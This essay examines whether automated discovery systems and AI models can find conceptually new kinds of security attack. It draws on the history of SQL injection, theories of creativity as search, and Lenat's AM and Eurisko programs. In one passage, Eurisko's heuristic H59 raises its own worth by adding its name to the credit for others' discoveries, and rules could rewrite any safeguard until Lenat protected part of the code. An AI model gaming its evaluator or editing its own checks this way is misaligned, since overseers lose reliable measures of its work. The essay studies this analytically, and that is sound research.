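# What past automated discovery programs show about AI finding new kinds of attack

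## What counts as a conceptually new attack

Automated discovery uses computer programs, and sometimes robots, to find new results. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s for chemistry, mathematics, physics and biology. In computer security, they have built programs that search other programs, or computer chips, for weaknesses. Critics of automated discovery say that people had already done the conceptual work, because most of what the systems found lay within a set of possible answers that their builders had defined.

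In security the complaint has practical consequences. If a machine finds ten thousand more weaknesses of a familiar kind, defenders have a lot of repair work to do, but they know what it involves. An attack of a kind nobody had conceived of would expose systems that experts had checked and thought sound. Whether a machine search can find such an attack, or only more examples of known kinds, depends heavily on what counts as new.

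### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

Rohlf (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says a software vulnerability is usually a flaw in a program's design or implementation that someone can use to compromise its security or functionality. An exploit is the input or program used to do this. An attack class is all the attacks that one idea makes possible. Memory corruption is a very old class, in which the attacker supplies input that makes a program write data outside the memory set aside for it.

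The term "zero-day" describes when attackers exploited a vulnerability, not whether the attack was conceptually new. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks zero-days, counts a vulnerability as one if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. A zero-day may therefore rest on an idea that is decades old.

A flaw that came to light in November 2026 was dangerous but not conceptually new. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) describes a vulnerability in OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs, that could let a stranger take over a server. It scores 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. One researcher at Calif, a security firm, found it in an hour with the help of AI, had a working exploit two hours later, and spent less than $200 on the model. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, identifies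 the model as a GPT-6 cyber model from OpenAI. The flaw is memory corruption, which Calif calls the most common class of vulnerability on the Internet. Its location was surprising because Java checks memory accesses automatically, which is partly why people choose it. The flaw was in hand-written low-level code underneath Java, where those checks don't apply.

### The parts of a discovery system

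One can describe any discovery system, from a 1960s chemistry program to a language model with tools, in terms of four parts. The representation is the vocabulary and data structures the system uses to express candidate answers. The operators are the rules that turn one candidate into another. The evaluator is the automatic or human test of whether a candidate is good. The starting knowledge is whatever the builders put in before the search.

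In fuzzing, for example, a tester runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour. If the target is a program that opens image files, the representation is a file, treated as a string of bytes. The operators flip a bit, delete a stretch of bytes, or splice two files together. The evaluator checks whether the target crashed. The starting knowledge is a folder of ordinary images, plus the builders' experience that crashes often point to memory corruption.

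The representation fixes the hypothesis space, the set of all candidate answers that the system can express. Call it H. The operators, applied over and over to the starting candidates, reach some part of H, which may be much less than the whole. Within any real budget of time and money the search visits only a part of what it could reach. The output is the set of visited candidates that the evaluator accepts. So a system can miss a discovery in four ways:

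- the answer is not in H at all;
- it is in H, but no chain of operators leads to it from the starting point;
- a chain exists, but the search runs out of time first;
- the search arrives at the answer and the evaluator rejects it.

The critics' charge is about H, as arguments over machine creativity tend to be. In security, the evaluator deserves at least as much attention.

### Three degrees of novelty

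A new instance is a previously unknown flaw of a known kind in a particular product, such as the Java flaw. A new technique is a new way to trigger or use a known kind of flaw, and it works on more than one product. A new framing is an idea that makes a whole kind of flaw visible for the first time, so that people begin to look for it. Spectre and Rowhammer both came with new framings. Spectre is a processor flaw from 2018 that, as Lawfare points out, sits in no single faulty line of code. In Rowhammer, heavy use of one row of a memory chip disturbs the rows beside it. The scale partly resembles the philosopher Margaret Boden's kinds of creativity.

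SQL injection, an attack on websites that store information in a database, has gone through all three degrees, and most of its history is public.

### SQL injection, from idea to mass attack

The hacker magazine Phrack (1998) released its 54th issue on 25 December 1998. One of its articles, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), described various weaknesses in websites that ran on Microsoft's Windows NT, such as sample files that owners had left on their servers and security checks that a visitor could bypass through a proxy. Near the end, the article discussed databases.

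A website that looks something up for a visitor usually sends its database a query, a command written in SQL (Structured Query Language). The programmer writes most of the query in advance and leaves a gap for what the visitor types, such as a phone number in one of the article's examples. The website joins the two and passes the database a single line of text. Nothing in that line marks where the programmer's words stop and the visitor's begin, so if the visitor types SQL, the database runs it with the same access as the website's own commands. The insight is that a machine may treat data as commands, which lets people "piggyback" commands onto the site's own, as rain.forest.puppy put it.

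The article added a way of looking at facts that were already public. No component had broken. Microsoft's database accepted several commands in one line by design, and when a colleague of the author reported this, Microsoft answered that it was not a problem. One of Microsoft's page formats even doubled any quotation mark in a visitor's text, presumably so that a surname with an apostrophe would not break the query. If so, some engineer had already seen the symptom and treated it as a nuisance.

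The framing was also incomplete at first. The article doesn't use the name "SQL injection", and its author had tested only one database product and asked readers whether others, such as Oracle and Informix, had the same weakness. The magazine's editor evidently did not see the article as the main attraction, because *Merry Christmas, and Happy Phrack 54* (route, 1998) advertised the issue with "OS detection, OS hardening, sniffer evasion, and more". Five months later, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, described a related attack on a second Microsoft database engine. It also made the general point that an attacker may be able to interfere with a query if a program fails to quote special characters in data correctly.

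It is less certain who had the idea first than the date suggests. Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away* (2015) says that Jeff Forristal, the man behind the pseudonym, "possibly" documented it first, and eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) also qualifies the claim. Forristal was not looking for a new kind of attack. In an interview for Kerner's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013), he recalled coming across it while writing about how to break into a Windows NT server, at a time when few websites used a full SQL database.

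The next advances were techniques. *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* (Litchfield, 2001) explained how an attacker could work out the structure of a hidden database from the error messages a website returned. Damele (2009) showed how to get from control of the database to control of the underlying operating system. Neither idea is obvious, and each works against many websites. But both start from the already known fact that a visitor's text can act as a command, and each adds a way to exploit it.

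Instances of SQL injection kept appearing for years after the 1998 article. Invicti, a company that writes about web security, counts 3,260 such flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities between 2003 and 2011. In 2009, a manager at IBM's security research group told eWeek that criminals had learned to use the flaw broadly only in the previous 12 to 18 months. The Pwnie Awards, which are computer security prizes, cited an upsurge of automated attacks in a single year that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites. Yet the flaw is not hard to prevent. The 1998 article already listed several defences, and nearly two decades later Horner and Hyslip, in *SQL Injection*, still called the countermeasures "relatively simple".

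By then the search was automated. A former hacker told Motherboard that a tool called sqlmap crawls a website, finds its forms, and submits text that might cause a database syntax error. The security researcher Troy Hunt filmed his three-year-old son carrying out an attack with a similar tool. The thousandth vulnerable website found this way has a real flaw that its owner should fix, but the person running the tool doesn't need any ideas of their own to find it.

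The hypothesis space of a form-filling fuzzer contained working examples of SQL injection before anyone described the attack in 1998. A web form that accepts thirty characters, chosen from 95 printable ones, has 95^30 possible entries, or about 2 × 10^59, and some of them would have made a vulnerable database run a second command. But an evaluator that watched for crashes would have rejected these entries, because the database would have run both commands correctly without crashing. sqlmap sends the same sort of text, but people who already understood SQL injection gave it starting knowledge that includes text likely to break a query, and an evaluator that counts a database error as a promising result.

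An example of an attack doesn't necessarily contain the idea behind it. A string of thirty characters can carry out the attack on one website, but it can't express the claim that websites in general mix up data and commands, which is what led people to look for more cases.

### Four questions for a claimed discovery

When someone reports that a machine has discovered something, four questions help to place the result on this scale.

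1. Who supplied the representation? If the builders picked a vocabulary in which the answer was easy to state, a good part of the discovery took place before anyone switched the system on.
2. Who supplied the evaluator? A crash is easy to detect. A breach in which everything works as designed is not, and somebody has to decide beforehand what will count as one.
3. Who recognised the result as important? A system may print a remarkable result among thousands of dull ones and leave a person to pick it out. People fail at this as well: Microsoft had a report of SQL injection in its hands and dismissed it.
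4. Could the result have been stated in the system's starting vocabulary? If it could not, and the system produced it all the same, that is the best evidence of a new framing.

For the Java flaw, the answers are fairly clear. Calif's staff chose the target, memory corruption was a familiar class with a clear test for success, and the firm credits AI with "the horsepower" and its researchers with "the context". The fourth question, whether the system could have stated the idea, is harder for language models in general. A fuzzer works in strings of bytes, which can't express a great many ideas. A language model works in ordinary language, which can express nearly any idea a person could have, so answering yes rules out very little. We still have to ask whether the search would have reached the idea, and whether anything in the system would have marked it as worth keeping.

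There are no sharp lines between the degrees, and some cases will stay arguable. The 1999 attack on a second database engine was another instance, but it also helped to show that the idea was general, which is part of what makes a framing. SQL injection itself looks less original when grouped with related attacks. Security people now class it as code injection, a wider family in which a program treats outside data as instructions, and rain.forest.puppy advised readers to think of the harder cases as being like writing a buffer overflow, an established attack that corrupts memory with overlong input. Someone who treats code injection as the framing could fairly call the 1998 article a new technique. The more useful test is what people did afterwards. Before the article, the owner of a database-backed website had no particular reason to check for this flaw; some years later, there were tools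 made only to check for it. A successful framing becomes starting knowledge for the next generation of search programs, which is one reason why a result that required a new idea in one decade can be routine in the next.

People seldom produce a new framing themselves, according to the CSET account. Most of the security issues they discover each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and finding a new class of vulnerability is "uncommon". Rohlf finds this encouraging for defenders, because even if language models mostly reproduce patterns from their training data, as critics say, most of the work requires something close to that. The claim that new classes are uncommon is an expert's judgement and isn't backed by a count, but it is consistent with the history of SQL injection, which has one disputed founding article and thousands of catalogued flaws.

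How rarely people discover new classes of attack affects how we should read a machine's record. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one human discovery in 10,000 opens a new class. A machine exactly as inventive as people would then have about a 90% chance of finding 1,000 flaws without finding a new class (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). It would have to find about 30,000 flaws before the chance of finding no new class fell to 5%. On that assumption, a system's record of a thousand new instances and no new class would not yet show that it is less inventive than the people it learned from.

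## Theoretical arguments about search and new concepts

Well before there were many machine discoveries to examine, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether a search can produce a new concept. Their arguments are still useful because they lead to different expectations about what a flaw-finding system will discover.

### Discovery as problem solving

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, thought that the theory of ordinary problem solving also explained scientific discovery. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argued that a large discovery breaks down into smaller problems, which people solve with the methods they use on any other problem. They accepted that science differs from a laboratory puzzle, because its goals are often vague (nobody could have said beforehand exactly what Darwin was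 looking for) and it involves many people over many years.

They meant what they called weak methods, which need little knowledge of the subject. With a four-digit combination lock, generate-and-test means trying combinations until one works, up to 10,000 of them. Heuristic search modifies earlier candidates, using their scores as a guide. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, someone can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Means-ends analysis measures the difference between a candidate and the goal, then picks a change that reduces it. If the lock displayed how far off each dial was, the second try would open it. The hypothesis space is the same 10,000 combinations in all three cases, and only the feedback changes.

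Experts mostly recognise the type of problem and apply a strong method made for it, rather than searching like this. Unexplored fields have no strong methods yet, so, as Simon and colleagues noted, revolutionary science looks more like a novice's work than an expert's.

Their evidence was two programs: Bacon, which rediscovered physical laws from data that people had prepared, and AM, which rediscovered concepts in elementary mathematics. They acknowledged that neither program had found anything unknown to science, and that until one did, a critic could say the programmers had implicitly built in the knowledge. They knew of no formal procedure for judging such a claim, and could only read the code for signs of built-in knowledge. Bacon worked out that water contains two units of hydrogen to one of oxygen, but they did not credit it with a theory of atoms because nothing in the program represented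 an atom.

It is also unclear where the space of candidates comes from. Bruce Buchanan, one of the builders of the early chemistry program Dendral, described discovery as culling reasonable candidates from "an appropriate set of possible candidates" (quoted in Darden 1997, *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*), but somebody has to supply that set. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, still lists a space of candidates, along with the data, among the things given at the start of a discovery task. A system's builders don't write out the candidates one by one, but their choice of starting point and operators determines what the system can consider.

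Simon (1987) argues in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that scientists search through several spaces, including spaces of problems, representations and instruments. If so, a search could also find a new way of representing a problem. That may be right, but it doesn't help much until someone describes how the search would work.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three ways of arriving at a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Another is to explore a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own, mostly unwritten, rules. The most radical is to transform the space by changing or dropping one of those rules. In Boden's example, chemists could not conceive of benzene as a ring while they took organic molecules to be strings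 of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that rule, and chemists spent many years exploring the compounds that this made thinkable.

Boden (1994) argued in *Precis of The creative mind* that a new combination of ideas is merely improbable, whereas transforming a conceptual space produces ideas that were impossible in the original space.

Boden concedes that there is no clear boundary between exploring and transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something the old rules excluded, so someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental or a tweak. SQL injection is hard to classify for a similar reason. We can say that rain.forest.puppy combined familiar facts about websites and databases, or that he dropped web programmers' unstated rule that whatever a visitor types is data. Both descriptions fit, so a new framing in security may require only a good combination of familiar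 facts.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Programs could produce endless combinations, but picking out the apt ones required everyday and cultural knowledge that no program had. Language models have since learned a great deal of that knowledge from text, so her ranking probably needs revising.

Boden reports that Pattee and Cariani doubted that programs could transform anything, because a program responds only to the kinds of data its designers foresaw. On their view, it might evolve a better eye but never the first light sensor. Boden's counterexample comes from the University of Sussex, where a team used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates designs and keeps the best, to produce oscillator circuits in real hardware. The final circuit accidentally became a crude radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer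 monitor. Its behaviour also depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in on a workbench. Nobody had planned for radio, but printed circuit boards can work as aerials. A search that runs on real equipment can therefore cover more possibilities than its builders realise. This could matter for attacks such as Rowhammer, which depend on the physics of a chip.

### Transformation as a search one level up

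Wiggins (2006) formalized Boden's idea in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. His universe, U, contains every possible concept. A set of rules, R, picks out the conceptual space, C, which contains the concepts in U that count as, say, chorales in the style of Bach. A second set, T, describes how a particular person or program searches for concepts, and a third, E, determines which concepts have value. R corresponds roughly to the representation, T to the operators and E to the evaluator.

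Separating R from T brings out a case that Boden's account had blurred, in which a concept lies inside C but T never reaches it. Changing T can make such a concept reachable without changing C.

Wiggins's main result is that transforming the space is also a search. The rules in R and T are strings in some language, so a program can search through sets of rules, using a second set of operators and a second evaluator. At a minimum, a new set of rules succeeds if it allows a new concept that is valuable under the old E. Kekulé's case fits this pattern because he changed R to allow rings but kept the same E, which was whether a structure explained the chemical data.

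Boden replied that a real distinction remains, because transforming a space changes some of its rules and exploring it does not. Wiggins could accept this and still claim that changing the rules requires no additional kind of process.

If he is right, following a program doesn't prevent a computer from transforming a space, since the program may include rules for changing other rules. Transformation would also be less impressive than it sounds, because a new R might add only one dull concept to C, while a long search through the old space might find something rare and important.

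The practical questions remain open. The upper search also has a fixed language, so the critics can make the same objection to it. To improve T, a system needs to know of some valuable concept that T misses, and Wiggins saw no clear way to pick one automatically, except at random or with an oracle, such as an exhaustive search or a human user. He also left for later work how a new idea could change E. In *A closer look at creativity as search*, Ritchie tidied up the formal details and let the upper level choose the standard of value along with everything else. But the upper level then needs its own standard for judging those standards, which somebody has to supply.

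### The objection that everything is already in the space

Wiggins pointed out that if C were the same as U, exploration could reach any concept and there would be nothing left to transform. Some real systems come close. A general-purpose programming language can express any computation a computer can carry out, so a system that can write any program has every computable hypothesis in its space from the start. AM stated its concepts in Lisp, one such language, and a language model can write Python.

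The fact that a machine's discovery was already in its search space doesn't settle the argument for the critics, because it doesn't show that the conceptual work was finished before the search began. Any theorem or attack that a person can write down in English is also already in a space, the finite strings of English letters, yet we don't credit Newton's laws to whoever invented the alphabet.

Whether a concept is in the search space does matter for narrow systems. Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of LEX, a program that learned rules of thumb for solving integrals. Its vocabulary had no terms for "odd" and "even". This became apparent only when LEX began working with rules that treat odd and even powers of trigonometric functions differently. More running time would not have helped, because LEX had no way to state the distinction.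 A more expressive vocabulary avoids this problem, but it creates an enormous space of possibilities, so success depends heavily on where the program searches.

### What a new concept costs

The best reply to the objection is that what matters is how much work it takes to find a concept, not whether the search space already contains it. Suppose a system builds candidates from 32 basic symbols, called primitives, and some useful concept takes eight of them to write. There are 32^8 strings of that length, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take almost 13 days, even though the concept was in the space from the start.

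Naming the concept makes it a 33rd symbol, so writing it takes one symbol instead of eight. The saving grows when other concepts use it. A second concept might contain the first one three times, along with five other symbols. Written in primitives, it would be 29 symbols long, and there are 32^29 strings of that length, or about 4.5 × 10^43. With the name, it would be eight symbols long, one of 33^8 strings, or about 1.4 trillion. At a million tests a second, the search would take more than 10^30 years without the name and 16 days with it.

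Each new name also enlarges the search. Starting from 32 symbols, adding one makes a search of all eight-symbol strings about 28% longer, and adding 32 useless ones would make it 256 times as long. A system that names every concept it comes across soon loses what it gained from naming, so it needs some way to tell which concepts are worth naming.

These figures are for a blind search, which treats every string alike. A system with good heuristics does much better. If training has raised the probability that a language model proposes the right string to one in a million, the model will need about a million attempts on average.

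Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973, is a method based on this way of counting. It runs every possible program at once and gives a program that is *l* bits long about 2^-*l* of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. If a program solves the problem, and its answer takes *t* seconds to produce and check, the search succeeds within roughly 2^*l* × *t* seconds. Eight symbols of five bits each make 40 bits, so with *t* at a millionth of a second the limit is again about 13 days.

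For problems whose answers are easy to check, no method is faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor as the problems get larger. But that constant can be enormous, because it is about 2^*l*, where *l* is the length in bits of the faster method's program. Giving a 40-bit concept a name of about 5 bits cuts its contribution to the constant from 2^40 to about 2^5.

Predicate invention is a term from inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is the mother of", and a program invents one when it defines and names a relation that was in neither the examples nor its starting vocabulary. A program that starts with only "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define "grandparent", one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father and so on. If it invents a relation that covers both mothers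 and fathers, which we would call "parent", it needs two rules for that relation and one for "grandparent". For ancestors ten generations back, it needs 1,024 rules without the invented relation and still three with it.

Inventing "parent" only saves effort, since anyone could replace the word with its definition. But no finite list of rules that mention only mothers and fathers can cover blood relatives at every distance. A few rules are enough once the program invents "ancestor", a relation defined in terms of itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor.

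Mass is an example from physics. Simon and colleagues discuss pairs of blocks joined by a spring. When someone stretches the spring and lets go, the ratio of the two blocks' accelerations is always the same for a given pair. An investigator with 100 blocks could keep a table of some 10,000 ratios, one for each pairing. Or they could suppose that every block has a mass, which takes 100 numbers and also predicts the ratio for pairs nobody has tried.

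This suggests a more precise version of the critics' charge, that the builders chose a vocabulary in which the answer was short. The answer's length in that vocabulary is then at least a rough measure of how much of the discovery the builders contributed. If it is two symbols long, they contributed most of it. Choosing a suitable vocabulary is difficult even for honest builders. Darden, who has built such systems, describes having to avoid both a program that trivially reproduces the known answer and one that can't find it at all. The builders' contribution is harder to measure with a language model, because how easily the model reaches an idea depends on training data that outsiders usually can't inspect.

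### What the evaluator doesn't register

A new concept that is easy to generate is no use if the search discards it. Suppose the evaluator gives the concept the same score as random junk, and the search keeps ten candidates out of every thousand. The concept then has a 1% chance of surviving one round and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving three. With more computing power, the search may generate the concept again, but it will probably discard it again before building on it. For example, a fuzzer that watched only for crashes would have scored SQL injection no higher than random junk.

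In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden expected AI to have more trouble judging new ideas than generating them. One reason she gives is that people find it hard to identify their own values and express them in a form a computer can use.

A search might still make a conceptual advance. Kekulé's ring passed a test that was older than the idea, because the test was only whether a structure explained the data. Security tests can be just as broad. A test for whether a visitor has read a record without permission could have detected SQL injection before anyone had thought of it, though somebody would have had to specify who may read what.

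The Sussex circuit is an awkward case. Its evaluator rewarded oscillation, so the search kept a receiver that picked up an oscillating signal. The team, rather than the search, worked out that the device was a radio when they investigated it afterwards.

Simon put a lot of weight on surprise, which may be the broadest test. He recalls studying in 1935 how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. His training in economics told him that officials should compare what the next dollar would achieve in each use, but he saw no sign that anyone did. The mismatch led him to ask how people decide when they can't work out the best choice, a problem he was still working on 52 years later. Without the economics, he says, the officials' behaviour would have seemed entirely natural. Surprise therefore requires a definite expectation, though not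 a list of things to look for. Microsoft had little reason to be surprised by SQL injection, because its database was working as designed.

### What each position predicts

These positions overlap, but they lead to different expectations about real systems.

| Position | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery is ordinary search (Simon and colleagues) | General methods move from rediscoveries to new results as programs gain knowledge and computing power | Large gains in both, and still no new concepts |
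| Transforming differs from exploring (Boden) | Many results within accepted styles, few that change the rules, and disputes about which ones do | Systems that change rules as easily and usefully as they explore |
| Transforming is search one level up (Wiggins) | Programs that can edit their own rules reach ideas the old rules excluded, if something guides the edits | Well-guided programs of this kind that never get beyond their old rules |
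| Cost decides | Finds cluster where the answer is short in the starting vocabulary, then dry up until someone adds a good concept | A steady supply of long, unfamiliar answers from a fixed vocabulary |
| The evaluator decides | New kinds of result follow new kinds of test | Systems that reliably build on ideas their test scores no better than junk |

We can tell the last two obstacles apart by changing one part of a system at a time. Suppose a tool that watches for crashes has stopped finding anything new. If the obstacle is that new ideas take too much computation to reach, a better vocabulary or much more computing power should get it going again. If the obstacle is the evaluator, those changes will only produce more crashes, and finding anything else will require a different test. Language models start with most of the vocabulary that people have, so many ideas should be easy for them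 to state. If they too find only known kinds of flaw, the first thing to check is what they, or the people running them, were testing for.

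## Programs that invented concepts: AM and Eurisko

As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Douglas Lenat found that a version of the critics' charge applied to his own work. He had written a program called Beings, in which about a hundred subroutines represented experts writing software together. He tested it by having it reproduce a well-known MIT program that learned to recognise arches built from blocks. Beings did this perfectly but could do nothing else, because he had given each expert only the few facts it needed for that job. Knowing the destination "makes it too easy to get there", he told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. He decided not to give his next program a fixed goal.

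AM explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve, defining new concepts and proposing possible relations between them (Lenat, 1976). Its successor, Eurisko, could also change its own rules.

### How AM worked

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, such as lists, union, deletion and equality. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Lenat stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with about 25 slots, such as definition, examples, generalisations and worth. The definition was a short program in Lisp, a language built around lists, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Most slots started blank, and everything AM did was an attempt to fill one in.

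AM chose which slot to work on from an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of equality. It rated each task by the reasons listed for doing it. AM took the highest-rated task, gathered the rules that applied to it, ran them, and went back to the agenda.

The rules were about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some filled in slots or added tasks to the agenda, while others defined new concepts or judged how interesting a concept was. According to one, if ten times as many things fail a yes-or-no test as pass it, a looser version may be more interesting. AM discarded dull new concepts, kept mildly interesting ones as entries in other concepts' slots, and gave very interesting ones their own frames, each with about two dozen more slots to fill.

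The heuristics therefore served as both operators and evaluator. Lenat's taste in mathematics affected what AM tried and also what it kept.

### From equality to prime numbers

AM's best-known chain of discoveries begins with equality.

1. Same length. AM looked for examples of equality and found very few, since two sets or lists picked at random are hardly ever identical. The rule about failed tests therefore called for a looser version. A Lisp test for equal lists compares the first items, then the second items, and so on to the end. Without the comparison of items, it checks only that both lists end at the same point.
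2. Number. One of the starting operations looks for a standard form, so that any two lists of the same length turn into the same thing. Replacing every item with one symbol, say T, does this. Any list of three items becomes T T T, which is the number three in tally marks.
3. Multiplication. Joining two tallies end to end adds them. Replacing every mark in one tally with a copy of the other, then joining the copies, multiplies them.
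4. Divisors. Another rule suggested studying the inverse of any interesting function. Multiplication turns 3 and 4 into 12, and its inverse leads from 12 back to the numbers that divide it.
5. Primes. When a function's results have an order, a further rule picks out the cases with extreme results. Looking for numbers with very few divisors leads to the primes, which have exactly two.

AM also followed the last rule in the other direction, to numbers with unusually many divisors, which the mathematician Ramanujan had studied in 1915.

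*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. AM conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), but it could not prove either. It found pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, in an unusual way, by looking for two primes that add up to a third. One of the two has to be 2, because two odd primes have an even sum, so the other prime and the total differ by two. But Lenat acknowledged that AM had found no mathematics on its own that was new to the world.

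He also explained how to collect such heuristics. You start with a known discovery, work out which simpler idea could have led to it and by what rule, and repeat until you reach ideas the discoverer already had. Then you run the rules forwards. In his example, the rule about extremes reduces the primes to divisors, and the rule about inverses reduces divisors to multiplication. A program that has both rules and multiplication is only two steps from the primes, so in this case the critics have a strong point. But the rules did have some use elsewhere. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was by his account almost as productive as before.

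After about 200 discoveries, AM began to find fewer good concepts. It defined numbers that are both odd and even, along with other concepts that had no examples or only one. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, but adding some new heuristics raised the hit rate only slightly.

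Lenat had noticed a deeper problem while drafting the thesis. In his notes, *Some Assumptions about Discovery* (1976), he wrote that momentous advances typically come from a brand-new heuristic or from a concept that no plausible operator connects to existing ones. He gave the example of Schrödinger's wave equation, "plucked out of thin air". AM could not produce such a concept. Lenat first defended the model by arguing that these cases are rare, then objected to his own defense: "But it DOES happen every now and then!! How?!"

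### The argument over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider fault in AI research, in which people build large, impressive programs without saying clearly what theory the programs contain. Lenat had said that AM's whole control structure was to take the top task from the agenda and try to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found that some rules did not fit this description because they depended on what AM had already tried. Other rules depended on undefined phrases, such as whether two expressions were "structurally similar". One rule gave priority to any concept the user had recently mentioned, so the user could steer the search, perhaps without meaning to.

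People also supplied the names. AM's version of the primes was a Lisp test with some examples attached, and a reader who knew number theory had to label them primes. That label can lead readers to credit the program with everything a mathematician knows about primes, most of which it could not represent.

Lenat accepted that the thesis had been sloppy in places. He had often coded several of the published rules as one, so the more than 240 rules listed in the thesis came to about 150 in the program, some of them very big.

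He gave a fuller answer the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), written with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They argued that the way AM represented concepts was crucial to its success. Lenat had already given an example in *EURISKO* (1983). AM's definition of a set of sets was a Lisp test for whether something is a set and all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" in both places defines a list of lists, another sensible concept. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and a surprisingly large share of them happen to describe useful mathematics. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

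Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated concepts. They found this interesting in itself, and a reason to look for languages with the same property in other fields. Their account also explains why AM stalled. As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind change to code that long rarely produces anything useful. The cost argument also predicts this pattern.

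I don't think this fully vindicates the critics. Alonzo Church, John McCarthy and others made Lisp fit mathematics for their own reasons, not so that AM would find the primes. But they had done that work before AM's search began. Lenat himself came to attach little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the notion of a bag, a collection that can contain repeats, which is a natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

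Better experiments might have settled more of this. Lenat tried removing or adding concepts and found that a few, including equality, greatly affected what AM did. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich still called AM a "methodological failure" in a Usenet post, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly argues that researchers need to test a claim of new concepts by removing parts of the system and measuring the effect, because an observer's impression of novelty isn't enough.

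### A program that changed its own rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, planning to treat heuristics as concepts too. Each heuristic would have a frame with slots, so a rule for generalising concepts could also generalise other rules. This is close to what Wiggins later described as a search one level up.

For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted mainly of an "if" slot and a "then" slot, some more than a page long, and changes to that much code nearly always broke it. Lenat gradually divided them into many smaller slots, each with one purpose, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. In effect, he had to design for heuristics the kind of fit that Lisp had already given AM. Eurisko did some of this work itself, defining about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

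Eurisko once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was no more useful than the old one. Eurisko deleted it and proposed several rules that would have prevented the mistake. The rule that survived best was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

Letting rules change other rules also produced strange bugs. A heuristic that Lenat calls H59 rose to nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Such bugs were hard to prevent because the rules could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, and he eventually had to put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it. Another heuristic called for removing all machine-made heuristics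 because they were terrible, but the problem ended when Eurisko deleted that heuristic as one of the first.

H59 exploited a flaw in the evaluator that was supposed to guide Eurisko's search. The search found this flaw without instructions to look for one. It was enough that credit raised a rule's worth and that rules could write to Eurisko's record of credit.

Eurisko's record in mathematics was modest. In 500 hours, it considered about 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought people might already have explored these subjects too thoroughly.

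Eurisko's work on Lisp exposed a software bug. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Using one of its heuristics, Eurisko proposed that running the fast test first might speed up the slow one. It did, which surprised Lenat. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp he was using, had made the slow test needlessly slow on identical objects. The bug was unrelated to security and was soon fixed, but Eurisko had found it without being given a description of it or told to look for bugs, because its evaluator measured speed.

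### The Traveller fleet contests

Eurisko's most famous result came from Traveller, a science-fiction game. In one of its tournaments, each player designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten settings each, which allows about 10^50 different ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

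Lenat had never played the game. He wrote its rules into Eurisko by hand as 146 concepts, each about half a page long, and added three heuristics for managing simulated battles. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. This was close to the design the game's makers had calculated to be best, and to what most other players would bring.

Eurisko changed the fleet, ran a battle between the new version and the old one, compared the two designs and proposed general rules to explain the result. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to guide the next changes. The search took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's count, some 10,000 battles. Every 12 hours or so of machine time, or about a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding ones he liked.

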